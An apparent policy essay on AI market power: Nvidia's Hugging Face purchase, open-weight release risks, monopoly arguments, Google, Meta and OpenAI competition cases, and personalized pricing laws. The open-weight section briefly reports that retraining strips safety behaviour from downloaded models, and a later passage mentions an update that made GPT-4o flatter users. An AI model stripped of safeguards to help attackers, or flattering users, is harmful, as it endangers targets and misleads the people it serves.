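The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department is also continuing a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Neither inquiry is evidence of wrongdoing, and the department may take no action. Nvidia's $40 billion attempt to buy the chip designer Arm collapsed in 2022 after competition authorities objected (The Next Web, 2026). The new deal looks easier to defend because Hugging Face's users could leave more easily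 than Arm's customers, who had few alternatives.

Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting restricted chips to China. Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief* reports that the chairman said the board would not reinstate him. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has pledged to keep supporting open-source AI, and the companies still expected the purchase to close in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Huang's successor may not feel bound by a promise he made in a blog post, but competition authorities could make Nvidia's promises binding as a condition of approving the deal.

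### Arming the attackers too

The main objection to spreading AI quickly is that it also gives dangerous abilities to criminals and hostile states. In late September Anthropic reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones, but the mechanism it describes is real. A developer of closed models can screen requests for help with hacking or biological weapons and shut down suspicious accounts. A downloaded model has no such screening, and Newsroom America reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Even the signatories of the industry letter concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

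Supporters of open release reply that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face's reliance on a Chinese open-weight model during the July attack supports this argument. But a free model helps only defenders who can use it. A software company with a security team can scan its code and fix the flaws it finds, while a small hospital running old software may have nobody to do either, and criminals need to find only one flaw. Open release is therefore much safer when finished security products and trained staff spread along with the models.

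Another reply is that open models are not the greatest danger. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the most urgent threat is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. He says today's open models can't start this process because they are not capable enough and the companies that use them lack the necessary compute. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models. His argument is persuasive about the risk of losing control of AI, but criminals could use a model to shut down a hospital even if it can't improve itself.

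In a staged release, a developer gives a new ability to selected defenders first, then to the public, and publishes the weights last, if at all. This gives the defenders time, but other developers don't have to follow the same schedule. Z.ai, for example, can publish a comparable model whenever it has one, so the delay lasts only until the first such model is published.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts that limit in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that society should prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. For hacking, this means finding and fixing flaws, and the White House launched a clearinghouse with industry in July 2026 to deal with them. The strength of her argument is that it doesn't depend on anyone's permission or restraint, since open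 models will arrive whether or not Washington approves of them.

The value of a delay depends on the danger. Programmers can often fix a software flaw in days, but users take longer to install the fix, so a six-month delay can make a real difference. Six months may be too short to develop, make and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen. Developers can also leave the most dangerous biology out of training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and their models resisted extensive retraining on the missing material, with little loss of other abilities. An attacker who already had the dangerous information could still give it to the model and ask for help using it.

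When the danger of publishing a model is uncertain, a developer has reason to wait, because it can publish later but can't undo a release. But waiting hurts the people whom the leading companies refuse to serve, and it prolongs those companies' advantage. For most abilities, such as translation or reading X-rays, the danger is too small to justify these harms. In biology, a developer may be able to remove a narrow body of knowledge and publish the model without it. Hacking is the hardest case, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as writing a good one.

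## Monopoly and abuse of a dominant position

Some AI abilities are probably too dangerous to publish, so a few companies will keep control of them even if most of the technology spreads. The oldest legal limit on what such companies may do is competition law, which Americans call antitrust. It restrains a single company mainly if it has a great deal of market power, and scholars disagree about whether any developer of AI models has enough or soon will.

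### Why AI might end up in few hands

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman warn that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Railways are the classic example, because the owner pays a high fixed cost to lay the track, then very little to carry one more passenger. An AI developer likewise spends heavily to train a model, then very little on each answer.

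Say that training a model costs F and that answering all the market's questions costs V. One company then spends F + V. Two companies that split the customers spend 2F + V between them, so the second company raises the total cost by the fraction

F/(F + V).

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib dispute the monopoly argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They give rough figures for OpenAI in 2025: $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to run its models and more than $13 billion in revenue. On those figures, a second company training its own model would add a sixth to the total cost, and the revenue could cover both. If use grew tenfold and training still cost $1 billion, the second company would add only 2%. If training costs also grew tenfold, it would again add a sixth. The monopoly argument therefore depends on whether training costs grow faster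 than demand. The figures leave out research and failed experiments, which a developer has to pay for again with every new generation of models.

A popular model might also become more popular over time, because more users give its developer more usage records to train on, and the improved model attracts still more users. Economists call this a network effect, and it helped Facebook grow so large.

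Another reason to expect concentration is that a few companies hold most of the markets for the chips and cloud services that AI developers use. According to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The 2026 figures for both are lower, but they use different measures, so the shares may not have fallen. Companies such as Google and Microsoft own cloud services, models and popular software. The OECD warns that they can favour their own products and bundle AI with them, and that they can cope with rising energy costs more easily than small rivals.

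### Competition between models so far

Model developers have not followed the pattern of the railways. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 models in use, up from 22. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% over the same period. It also found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Models usually kept that position for only a few months.

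The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few companies hold most of it. The OECD's price index measures only the price per token, so a customer who uses more tokens can pay more even as the index falls, especially with AI agents, which carry out whole tasks for a user.

Goldstein and Salib attribute the competition to how cheaply followers can catch up, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given result. Performance also rises slowly with computation, so a follower that spends a tenth as much on computation ends up only somewhat behind. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a better model, in late 2024. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out its research costs. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves them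 out too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt the network effect. Developers now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This depends more on good problems than on having many users. Too much training on users' reactions can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update led GPT-4o to flatter users. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again for work a model has to learn in the real world, such as an electrician's.

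The evidence supports them on models that the public can use. But their essay deliberately leaves out chips, cloud computing and the effects of owning several layers of the industry, whereas Narechania and Sitaraman are writing about the whole industry. They also agree that chips and cloud look substantially more concentrated. Cheap copies of last year's model also do little to help someone who needs a hacking tool that its developer shares only with selected users.

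### Whether some market power is useful

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before one company entrenches itself and can fight regulation. The options they give include regulating AI companies like utilities, with rules on price and quality, funding new competitors, creating a public AI service, and giving users a share in profits and control.

Goldstein and Salib suggest doing nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize for work on how innovation drives growth. In Aghion and Howitt's model, a company innovates most when it has enough competition to need a better product and enough market power to profit from making one. Patents work on the same principle. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to that point, with about four companies at the frontier and followers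 that take away their extra profits within months. A regulator that fixed prices and quality would have to guess which kind of research will succeed, and even the best researchers disagree about that.

Their objection to utility regulation is convincing while the technology changes this fast. It is weaker against rules that keep markets open, which would leave developers free to pursue whatever research they chose. Their case for doing nothing depends on competitors continuing to catch up. If a company's extra profits lasted five years instead of six months, those profits would reward past success more than new work. The OECD rightly warns that early government action may hamper innovation, but that concentration may be hard to undo by the time it is obvious.

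### Why personal agents may be harder to leave

Both sides of that dispute focus mostly on models, which people can switch between easily. Since mid-2026 Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX have all offered personal agents that buy products, send emails and make reservations for their users. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026), a report by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns that these agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies.

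*AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (von Thun, 2026) argues that an agent that knows a user's tastes and works through her bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot. This differs from a network effect because what the agent learns about one user makes it more useful only to her, and she loses that benefit if she switches. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that network effects alone don't create monopolies where switching is easy, but agents could make switching hard.

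Suppose a rival agent would be worth b more to her each month, and that moving would cost her s in time and trouble. She gains by moving only if the rival stays better for longer than

s/b

months. If b is $10 and s is $60, the rival has to stay ahead for more than six months. The median stay in first place among models is about seven weeks. She may well decide to wait, since her own agent's developer will probably catch up soon. The quick turnover that keeps developers competing over models could therefore make people less willing to change agents. An agent's quality depends on more than its model, though, so a rival's advantage might last longer than seven weeks.

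Google bundles Gemini with Search and Android, Meta bundles its agent Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around their assistants. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicted that existing or aspiring platform companies would control the first successful agents, partly because users like the convenience of companies they already know and partly because platforms can buy or obstruct newcomers. The prediction looks accurate so far, although OpenAI and Anthropic entered the market without an existing platform to build on.

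According to etailment's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), if many people used the same agent, sellers would depend on its algorithm to reach customers. Colville expects a dominant agent to charge merchants high commissions and steer users towards partners and advertisers. He accepts that these risks are lower if people can easily change agents.

Other large companies may stop any agent from becoming that powerful. The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you* reports that Amazon has blocked Muse, Delta Air Lines has prevented agents from booking flights, and JPMorgan Chase plans to keep outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Meta has made deals with Walmart, Gap and other retailers instead. Blocking agents protects big shops and banks from the agents' owners, but it doesn't help users much, because their agents then search only where the owner has an agreement. The products are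 a few months old, so strong lock-in is still a forecast.

In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already covers part of the problem. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI* explains that a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give rival agents the same access to its features as its own agent, and must let users uninstall its agent unless the device needs it. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed measures that would apply the access rule to AI services on Google's Android for the first time, according to Bruegel (2026), a Brussels research institute. Equal access gets a rival agent onto the phone but doesn't give it what the old agent has learned about the user, so it removes only part of the difficulty of switching. Von Thun also wants bans on surveillance and a duty on agents to act in the user's interest.

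### What a competition case has to prove

Someone who accuses a company of abusing a dominant position has to define the market, show that the company dominates it, and show that it did something the law forbids. The company can then try to justify what it did.

A market in this sense includes every product that enough customers would switch to if prices rose a little. Suppose an authority thinks that AI models for professional programmers form a market of their own. It imagines that one company owns them all and raises the price by 5%. If each $100 of sales costs $40 to supply, a sale that earned $60 before the rise earns $65 after it. The imaginary monopolist still gains if it keeps more than 60/65 of its sales, so it can lose up to about 7.7% of them. For a price rise t and a profit margin m, both as fractions of the old price, the most it can lose is

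t/(t + m).

If more than 7.7% of sales would go elsewhere, for example because programmers would go back to writing code themselves, the market is wider than the authority thought. The test can mislead if the price is already too high. A monopolist raises its price until any further rise would drive away too many customers, and at that price even poor substitutes look like competition. For free products, authorities can instead ask how many users would leave if quality fell.

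A company is dominant if it can act largely without regard to its competitors and customers. Authorities start from its market share, but they also ask whether rivals could enter or grow. A company with 70% of a market would have a good defence if it lost first place every two months.

| | US Sherman Act, Section 2 | EU treaty, Article 102 | China's Anti-Monopoly Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | No fixed line, but courts rarely find monopoly power below 50% | 50% normally indicates dominance, which is unlikely below 40% | Law presumes dominance at 1/2 for one company, 2/3 for two together and 3/4 for three |
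| Very high prices alone | Legal | Can be an abuse | Can be an abuse |
| Companies not yet dominant | Law also forbids attempts to monopolize | Not covered | Not covered |
| Main penalties | Court orders, and triple damages for private victims | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and orders | Fines of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales, and orders |

China's presumptions of dominance help the authority because the company has to rebut them. A company with less than a tenth of the market isn't presumed dominant, even if it belongs to a leading pair or trio. Chinese law also expressly forbids dominant companies to abuse their position through data, algorithms, technology or platform rules.

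Some conduct can break all three laws, such as exclusive contracts that keep rivals away from customers, or selling one product only to people who also take another. In 2021 China fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for forcing merchants to sell on its platform and not on competitors'. The laws differ most on exploiting customers. A lawful American monopolist may charge whatever people will pay. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, is what attracts talent and investment. Goldstein and Salib's argument is a newer version of the same idea. The EU and China can act against unfair prices, but their regulators seldom do because a fair price is hard to determine.

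A company's justification for its conduct must rest on something other than a wish to get rid of rivals. In 2001, the appeals court in the US case against Microsoft held that once the government shows harm to competition, the company may point to a benefit, such as a better product. The government must then show that the benefit is not real or that the harm outweighs it. European law allows similar defences, and the Chinese law forbids several kinds of conduct only when the company has no good reason for them.

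US, EU and Chinese competition law all allow a company to gain a lead by offering a better product. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court distinguished wilfully acquiring or keeping a monopoly from growing through a superior product, business skill or luck. The EU's Court of Justice accepts that fair competition can drive less efficient companies out of the market, and Chinese law prohibits abusing a dominant position but not holding one. A company whose better coding model ruined its rival would therefore not break any of these laws by doing so.

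### Google's search monopoly and Gemini

The American case against Google shows how a ruling about an older product can reach AI. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had broken Section 2 by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. Google handled about 90% of searches in the United States and had paid more than $26 billion for such deals in 2021. The judge found that Google broke the law by using the contracts to keep rivals from getting enough users to improve, not by having a good search engine.

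The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale, but he banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google may still pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but it can't forbid the phone maker to install ChatGPT too, or require it to install Gemini in order to license Google's app store. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors. A later order limited its default deals to one year.

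Nobody had proved that Google had a monopoly in AI. Mehta still included Gemini in his order so that Google could not repeat in AI what it had done in search. He was more cautious about other remedies because chatbots had begun to compete with search and their developers had plenty of money. This was a sensible response to a market that was changing during the trial. But the order mainly governs Google's dealings with other companies and leaves it free to build Gemini into its own search engine, which is the bundling that worries Colville. Both sides appealed in early 2026, so the final decision on these terms rests with a higher court.

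### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Two European cases concern a company that controls a route to customers. People could once talk to ChatGPT and other chatbots inside WhatsApp, which Meta owns. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses so that, from 15 January 2026, companies whose main service was an AI assistant could no longer offer it on WhatsApp, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed. Businesses of other kinds could still use AI to serve their customers there. A hotel, for example, could use it to answer guests.

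Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend new terms that barred rival chatbots from WhatsApp in Italy while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened a case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose a similar interim order. In March Meta offered to let rival chatbots use WhatsApp in Europe for twelve months, for a fee. Interim orders are meant to prevent harm that a final decision could not repair, such as users settling on Meta AI because rival chatbots have gone. They don't decide whether Meta abused a dominant position.

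Dominance is easier to argue in messaging than in AI models, because WhatsApp is the main messaging app in much of Europe and people can't usefully switch unless their friends do too. Meta is accused of abusing that position to win a second market, AI assistants. It answered that it had built WhatsApp's business service for customer messages, that chatbots strained its systems, and that people could reach rival assistants through apps and websites.

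A company usually has no duty to share what it has built. Under the Court of Justice's *Bronner* ruling of 1998, a dominant company must share only if its rival can't do business without access, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from that rival, and there is no good reason for the refusal. Most chatbot companies could do business without WhatsApp. But in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto system for cars, the court relaxed the rule for platforms that their owner has opened to other companies. A rival no longer has to prove that such a platform is indispensable, although the owner may still refuse access for reasons such as safety. WhatsApp's business service looks like such a platform, which helps the authorities. The court also allowed the owner to charge a reasonable fee, so the dispute may depend on whether Meta's fee is low enough for chatbot companies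 to pay.

### OpenAI and Cursor

The case is harder when the supplier is strong but perhaps not dominant. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models from several developers. SpaceX, which already owned the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models before then.

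In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, and that it gave the longest notice the contract provided. It said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI trained its models on OpenAI's output. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure".

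OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it sells Codex, a rival programming tool, and its models compete with xAI's Grok models. Suppose SpaceX had brought a competition case.

It would first have had to define the market. OpenAI would have all of a market limited to its own models, but courts rarely accept a market with a single brand. Cursor's experience suggests a wider one. Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Claude already handled a large share, and Anthropic promised more computing power for it, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports. Cursor had also built a coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Truell had reason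 to play down the damage, and one tool's traffic can't define a market, but the 5% figure still makes it hard to argue that Cursor had no alternative.

OpenAI's dominance would be hard to show. Parekh estimates that OpenAI earns less revenue than Anthropic, so it has less than half of even their combined revenue. Those estimates include chatbot subscriptions and other products, so they are a poor measure of the market for coding models. China's rule, however, would presume that both companies were dominant if they together had two thirds of the relevant market, and they would have to rebut this by showing that they compete fiercely. They could probably do so, given how often first place changes hands.

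If SpaceX somehow proved dominance, it would have a better argument about conduct. American law lets companies choose their customers, with a narrow exception from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). In that case, the owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with its only local competitor and refused even to sell it lift tickets at the normal price. Giving up good business suggested that the owner wanted to drive the competitor out. OpenAI, too, was ending a relationship of nearly four years and turning down revenue, but it had a contractual right to leave and gave a reason unrelated to driving Cursor out of business. In Europe, SpaceX could rely on the Android Auto ruling, because OpenAI sells access to its models so that others can build on them.

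OpenAI's justification is strong in one respect, because distillation can help a rival get close to the leader's abilities cheaply and Musk had admitted to it. But Cursor's users could still have reached OpenAI's models with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, so some of the output would have continued to pass through software that SpaceX owned. OpenAI could answer that a direct contract involves far more traffic. A court would also ask whether stricter terms could have protected OpenAI without a cutoff.

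OpenAI and SpaceX resolved the dispute by agreeing to stricter terms. OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new date. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Grok Build keeps OpenAI's models and gets the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build* reports that the deal contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company has published the financial terms, and Clubic notes that the protections are vague. The agreement makes a cutoff look less necessary than OpenAI had claimed, though SpaceX might not have accepted the protections without the threat of one.

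SpaceX would probably have lost such a case on dominance under all three laws. That seems right for a rich company with several other suppliers, but the same result would be harsher on a start-up that had built its whole product around one developer's model. Etailment notes that switching gets more expensive as a company fits its processes and data more closely to one model. A developer with 30% of the market could ruin such a customer, yet American and EU law would be unlikely to treat that developer as dominant on its own. Chinese law would presume it dominant only if it and one or two large rivals together held enough of the market. German law protects companies that depend on a particular supplier, even if that supplier is not dominant.

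Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes neutrality rules for developers that compete with their own customers. It says the Digital Markets Act's bans on favouring one's own services would fit, but that the Commission decided not to extend the Act to generative AI. A neutrality rule would need an exception for customers that copy the model or endanger the public, and developers would try to apply it broadly. But requiring a developer to give a regulator its reasons before cutting off a customer would help a start-up more than a right to sue afterwards.

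### What competition law leaves out

Competition law protects people mainly by keeping markets open. The airline ticket platform that doubled a grieving woman's fare could do so with a small market share, and the government agency that bought a man's phone records was not competing with anyone. Even in a case against a dominant company, a rival that was shut out usually has a clearer claim than customers who unknowingly got a slightly worse product.

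The law is also slow compared with AI. The US government sued Google in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got its remedy in September 2025, with the appeals still to come. ChatGPT appeared during the case and changed the market that the judge was trying to repair. Interim orders like Italy's are faster, but authorities can justify them only when serious harm is likely and the case already looks strong. By the time a company loses, it may have kept its advantage for years, and a fine doesn't give its rivals the users they would have had.

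Competition law does even less to limit political power. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible economy in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Together they do about 6% of the world's work, and competition keeps their profit margins near 1%. Goldstein and Salib call these companies immensely powerful, but none has market power, so a competition authority would have little to object to. Colville worries that whoever controls AI agents will decide what news people see and could threaten their access to essential services. Competition reduces that danger as long as the companies want different things and users can tell when an agent is misleading them. If a president pressed all four companies to make their AI's answers favour him, and each gave in separately, competition law would provide no clear grounds for action against any of them.

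## Personalized prices

Competition law does little for a customer like the grieving woman who paid double for her flight, so legislators have begun to write separate rules for prices that sellers set from personal data. China adopted such rules in 2021, and American states and cities have followed since 2025. Supporters of these laws say personal data lets sellers charge people more. It can, but it can also let them serve people who would otherwise go without. There is less evidence of what sellers do than one might expect from the number of new laws.

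### Prices that vary for different reasons

Personalized pricing means setting a price for a person or group based on data about them. US lawmakers often call it surveillance pricing. For example, a seller might charge two people different prices for the same item at the same moment because of what it knows about each of them.

Dynamic pricing usually means changing a price with supply and demand. A taxi app that raises its fares for everybody when it rains is using dynamic pricing, which requires no information about the passengers. Maryland's law, however, uses "dynamic pricing" to mean personalized pricing. An app can also adjust prices to demand and personalize them at the same time.

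A student discount at the cinema is a personal price, but the cinema publishes the rule and every student gets the same price. A supermarket app might send one shopper a coupon because software predicts she is about to switch shops. She can't see the rule, and her neighbour can't ask for the same coupon. These laws are hard to write mostly because they have to separate the two kinds of discount.

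Price-fixing through shared software, unlike personalized pricing, doesn't require data about individual customers. If a city's large landlords all give their private rent figures to the same program and follow its recommendations, rents may rise for every tenant alike. Legislators therefore treat this as a matter for competition law. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* (2026), a law firm's guide to the state rules, separates tools that use competitors' data from tools that use customers' data. Since January 2026, California has banned companies from using pricing tools that rely on competitors' data as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Connecticut bans software that advises landlords on rents using competitors' private data, and Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127241* (2025) bans algorithmic rent-fixing.

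### When personal prices help buyers

Suppose a shop has no costs and six possible buyers, two of whom would pay up to 10 for its product and four up to 4. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it does best at 4, earning 24 from all six buyers rather than 20 from two. The two who would have paid 10 each save 6, so the buyers gain 12 in total. If the shop knows what each person would pay, it charges two of them 10 and the others 4. It earns 36 and the buyers gain nothing. The same six people get the product either way, so the personalized prices only move 12 from the buyers to the shop.

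The result changes if three buyers would pay 10 and three would pay 4. The best single price is now 10, which earns 30, while a price of 4 would earn 24. At 10, three people go without. But suppose the shop can offer a lower price to a group made up of one high-value buyer and the three low-value ones, such as four pensioners, one of whom is rich. A price of 4 earns 16 from that group and a price of 10 earns only 10, so the shop charges the group 4 and the other two buyers 10. Its profit rises from 30 to 36, everybody gets the product, and the rich pensioner pays 6 less than they were willing to. The shop and the buyers as a group are both better off than under a single price.

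With a high value H and a low value L, the shop charges a group the low price if the share of high-value buyers in the group is less than

L/H.

Here that is 40%. High-value buyers make up a third of the first market, half of the second, and a quarter of the discount group.

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015), by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris, shows how personalized prices can divide the gains from trade between a single seller and its buyers. The seller never earns less than it would with one price for everyone, because it can always ignore the data. Buyers never end up worse off than if they had bought nothing. The combined gains of both sides can't exceed the total value of serving everyone who would pay more than the cost. The paper proves that every division of the gains within these limits can result from some way of grouping the buyers.

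In the second market the total value is 42 and the shop earns at least 30, so the buyers could gain at most 12. They would gain that much if the discount group held two high-value buyers and three low-value ones and the shop charged the group the lower price, which it could do without loss because it would earn 20 from the group at either price. In the first market the shop earns 24 out of a possible 36 with a single price, so the buyers already have the most they can get, and no use of data could help them.

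The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but the seller usually decides how to group people. If the shop in the second market knew exactly what each buyer would pay, it would charge each that amount and earn 42, and the buyers would gain nothing. Buyers gained from the discount group only because it mixed people willing to pay different amounts. This is an economic reason for a law to treat broad public categories, such as pensioners, more leniently than individual profiles.

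Competition can reverse this result. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in 1988 that personal prices can be lower for almost everyone when two rivals both know the customers. In a simple example, two shops with no costs stand at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread evenly between them. A customer would pay 10 to avoid walking the whole street. If each shop has to set one price, both charge 10. If both know where everyone lives, each is willing to cut its price almost to zero to win a customer, so the nearer shop can charge only what the customer would pay to avoid the extra walk to the other. Someone next door to a shop still pays 10, someone a quarter of the way along pays 5, and someone in the middle pays almost nothing.

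That result holds only if rivals know the customer equally well and customers compare offers. It fits two phone companies competing for each other's subscribers better than it fits a woman booking the first flight home. A law that forbids personal discounts could therefore protect her but also stop a newcomer from offering an established company's customers a better deal.

### What researchers have found sellers doing

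The best evidence from a real business comes from ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, describes two experiments the company ran in 2015, when its usual price was $99 a month. In the first, it showed nearly 8,000 potential new customers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. Dubé and Misra used the results to train a model that predicted how each customer would respond to a price, based on what the customer had entered when signing up, such as the location and type of business. In the second experiment, more than 5,000 other customers saw either the usual price, a flat $249 or a personal price set by the model.

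ZipRecruiter had been charging too little. A higher single price raised expected profit by 55%, and personal prices raised it by a further 19%. More than 60% of customers would pay less under personal prices than under the higher single price, but customers as a whole would be worse off, because the minority would lose more than the majority saved. When Dubé and Misra simulated sellers with more and less detailed data, customers did not always lose more as the data became more detailed, which fits the example of the discount group.

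The sponsors of a proposed ban in New York State write in Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul* that ZipRecruiter raised its profits by 84% by using data on location, industry and employer benefits. About two thirds of an increase that size came from raising a price that was too low, which required no personal data. The customers were businesses that had typed in the information themselves. ZipRecruiter's experiment still shows that a seller can profit from personal prices using a few answers on a sign-up form, without tracking people across the internet.

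A test of the grocery delivery company Instacart had more influence on legislators. Consumer Reports and two campaign groups had nearly 400 people shop for the same basket at the same time, and published the results in December 2025. Some products cost up to 23% more for one shopper than for another, according to Consumer Reports' *Seattle City Council votes to ban surveillance pricing in sale of groceries*. GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores* (2026) reports that the total for the same cart at one Safeway near Seattle varied by roughly $10, and only 8% of shoppers got the lowest price.

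The test did not show that Instacart used personal data. GeekWire describes the price differences as randomized experiments on how sensitive shoppers were to price, not prices set from individual profiles. That weakens the estimate that the practice could cost a family more than $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the high prices, and if prices were randomized again for each order, the high and low ones would largely cancel out. But ZipRecruiter began with random prices, and a company that runs such a test collects much of the data it would need to personalize prices later. Instacart ended its price tests soon after the report, though retailers and food brands can still try out different promotions on its platform.

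In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published first findings from the documents of six companies that sell pricing tools. The National Law Review lists them as Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey. The FTC found that some of these companies could use detailed consumer data to set individual prices and discounts, and gave the example of a cosmetics company that aims promotions at particular skin types and skin tones. The six had as many as 250 clients, from grocers to clothing chains.

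To protect trade secrets, the FTC gave only hypothetical examples, such as software that identifies a new parent and shows higher prices for baby products. The Record, a news site, pointed out that the findings don't make clear how extensively each company profiles consumers. The findings are good evidence that a shop can buy such tools, but they don't show how often shops use them to raise anyone's price.

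Some other examples in the debate are weaker. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* quotes the New York City Council as saying that a former economist at a ride-hailing company revealed that its app raises prices when a passenger's phone battery is low. The story seems to come from Keith Chen, who headed economic research at Uber. He told the American broadcaster NPR in 2016 that people with low batteries were more willing to accept high prices, but that Uber did not use this to set fares. More recently, Consumer Reports found that Uber and Lyft routinely quote different customers significantly different prices for the same ride at roughly the same time. The cause could be personal data, random tests or demand that changes from second to second, and outsiders can't tell which.

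### What the American laws forbid

The state and city laws differ in which sellers they cover and in whether they forbid all personal prices or only higher ones. This comparison draws on Greenberg Traurig, Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026). The details of the Maryland penalties come from Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues' *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing* (2026), and the Seattle details come from GeekWire's August account of the bill, published before the final amendments.

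| Law and start date | What it forbids | Main exemptions | Penalties and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure law, 10 November 2025 | Showing a price that an algorithm set from personal data without a label | Location data used to price a trip | Up to $1,000 per violation; attorney general |
| Maryland, 1 October 2026 | Large food shops and delivery services raising one person's price for untaxed food | Promotions, loyalty schemes, cost differences, prices offered in return for data | Up to $10,000, or $25,000 for repeat violators; attorney general, after 45 days to put things right |
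| Connecticut, 1 July 2027 | Retailers and delivery services setting prices from personal data; other online sellers must label increases | Posted discounts, loyalty schemes, cost differences | Unfair trade practice; attorney general only |
| New Jersey, 1 August 2027 | Anyone varying grocery prices by personal data, up or down | Discounts on public and uniform terms, opt-in loyalty schemes, reasonable cost differences | Attorney general; shoppers can also sue for triple damages |
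| Seattle, after a one-year phase-in | Large grocers and delivery apps setting prices from personal data | Loyalty schemes, volume discounts, manufacturers' coupons, broad groups | Up to $3,000, then $10,000; city, and shoppers against larger chains |
| New York City, one year after signing | Algorithmic prices that differ by personal data, for goods and services generally | Loyalty schemes, groups people say they belong to, purchase history with that business | Up to $1,000 per violation; city only |
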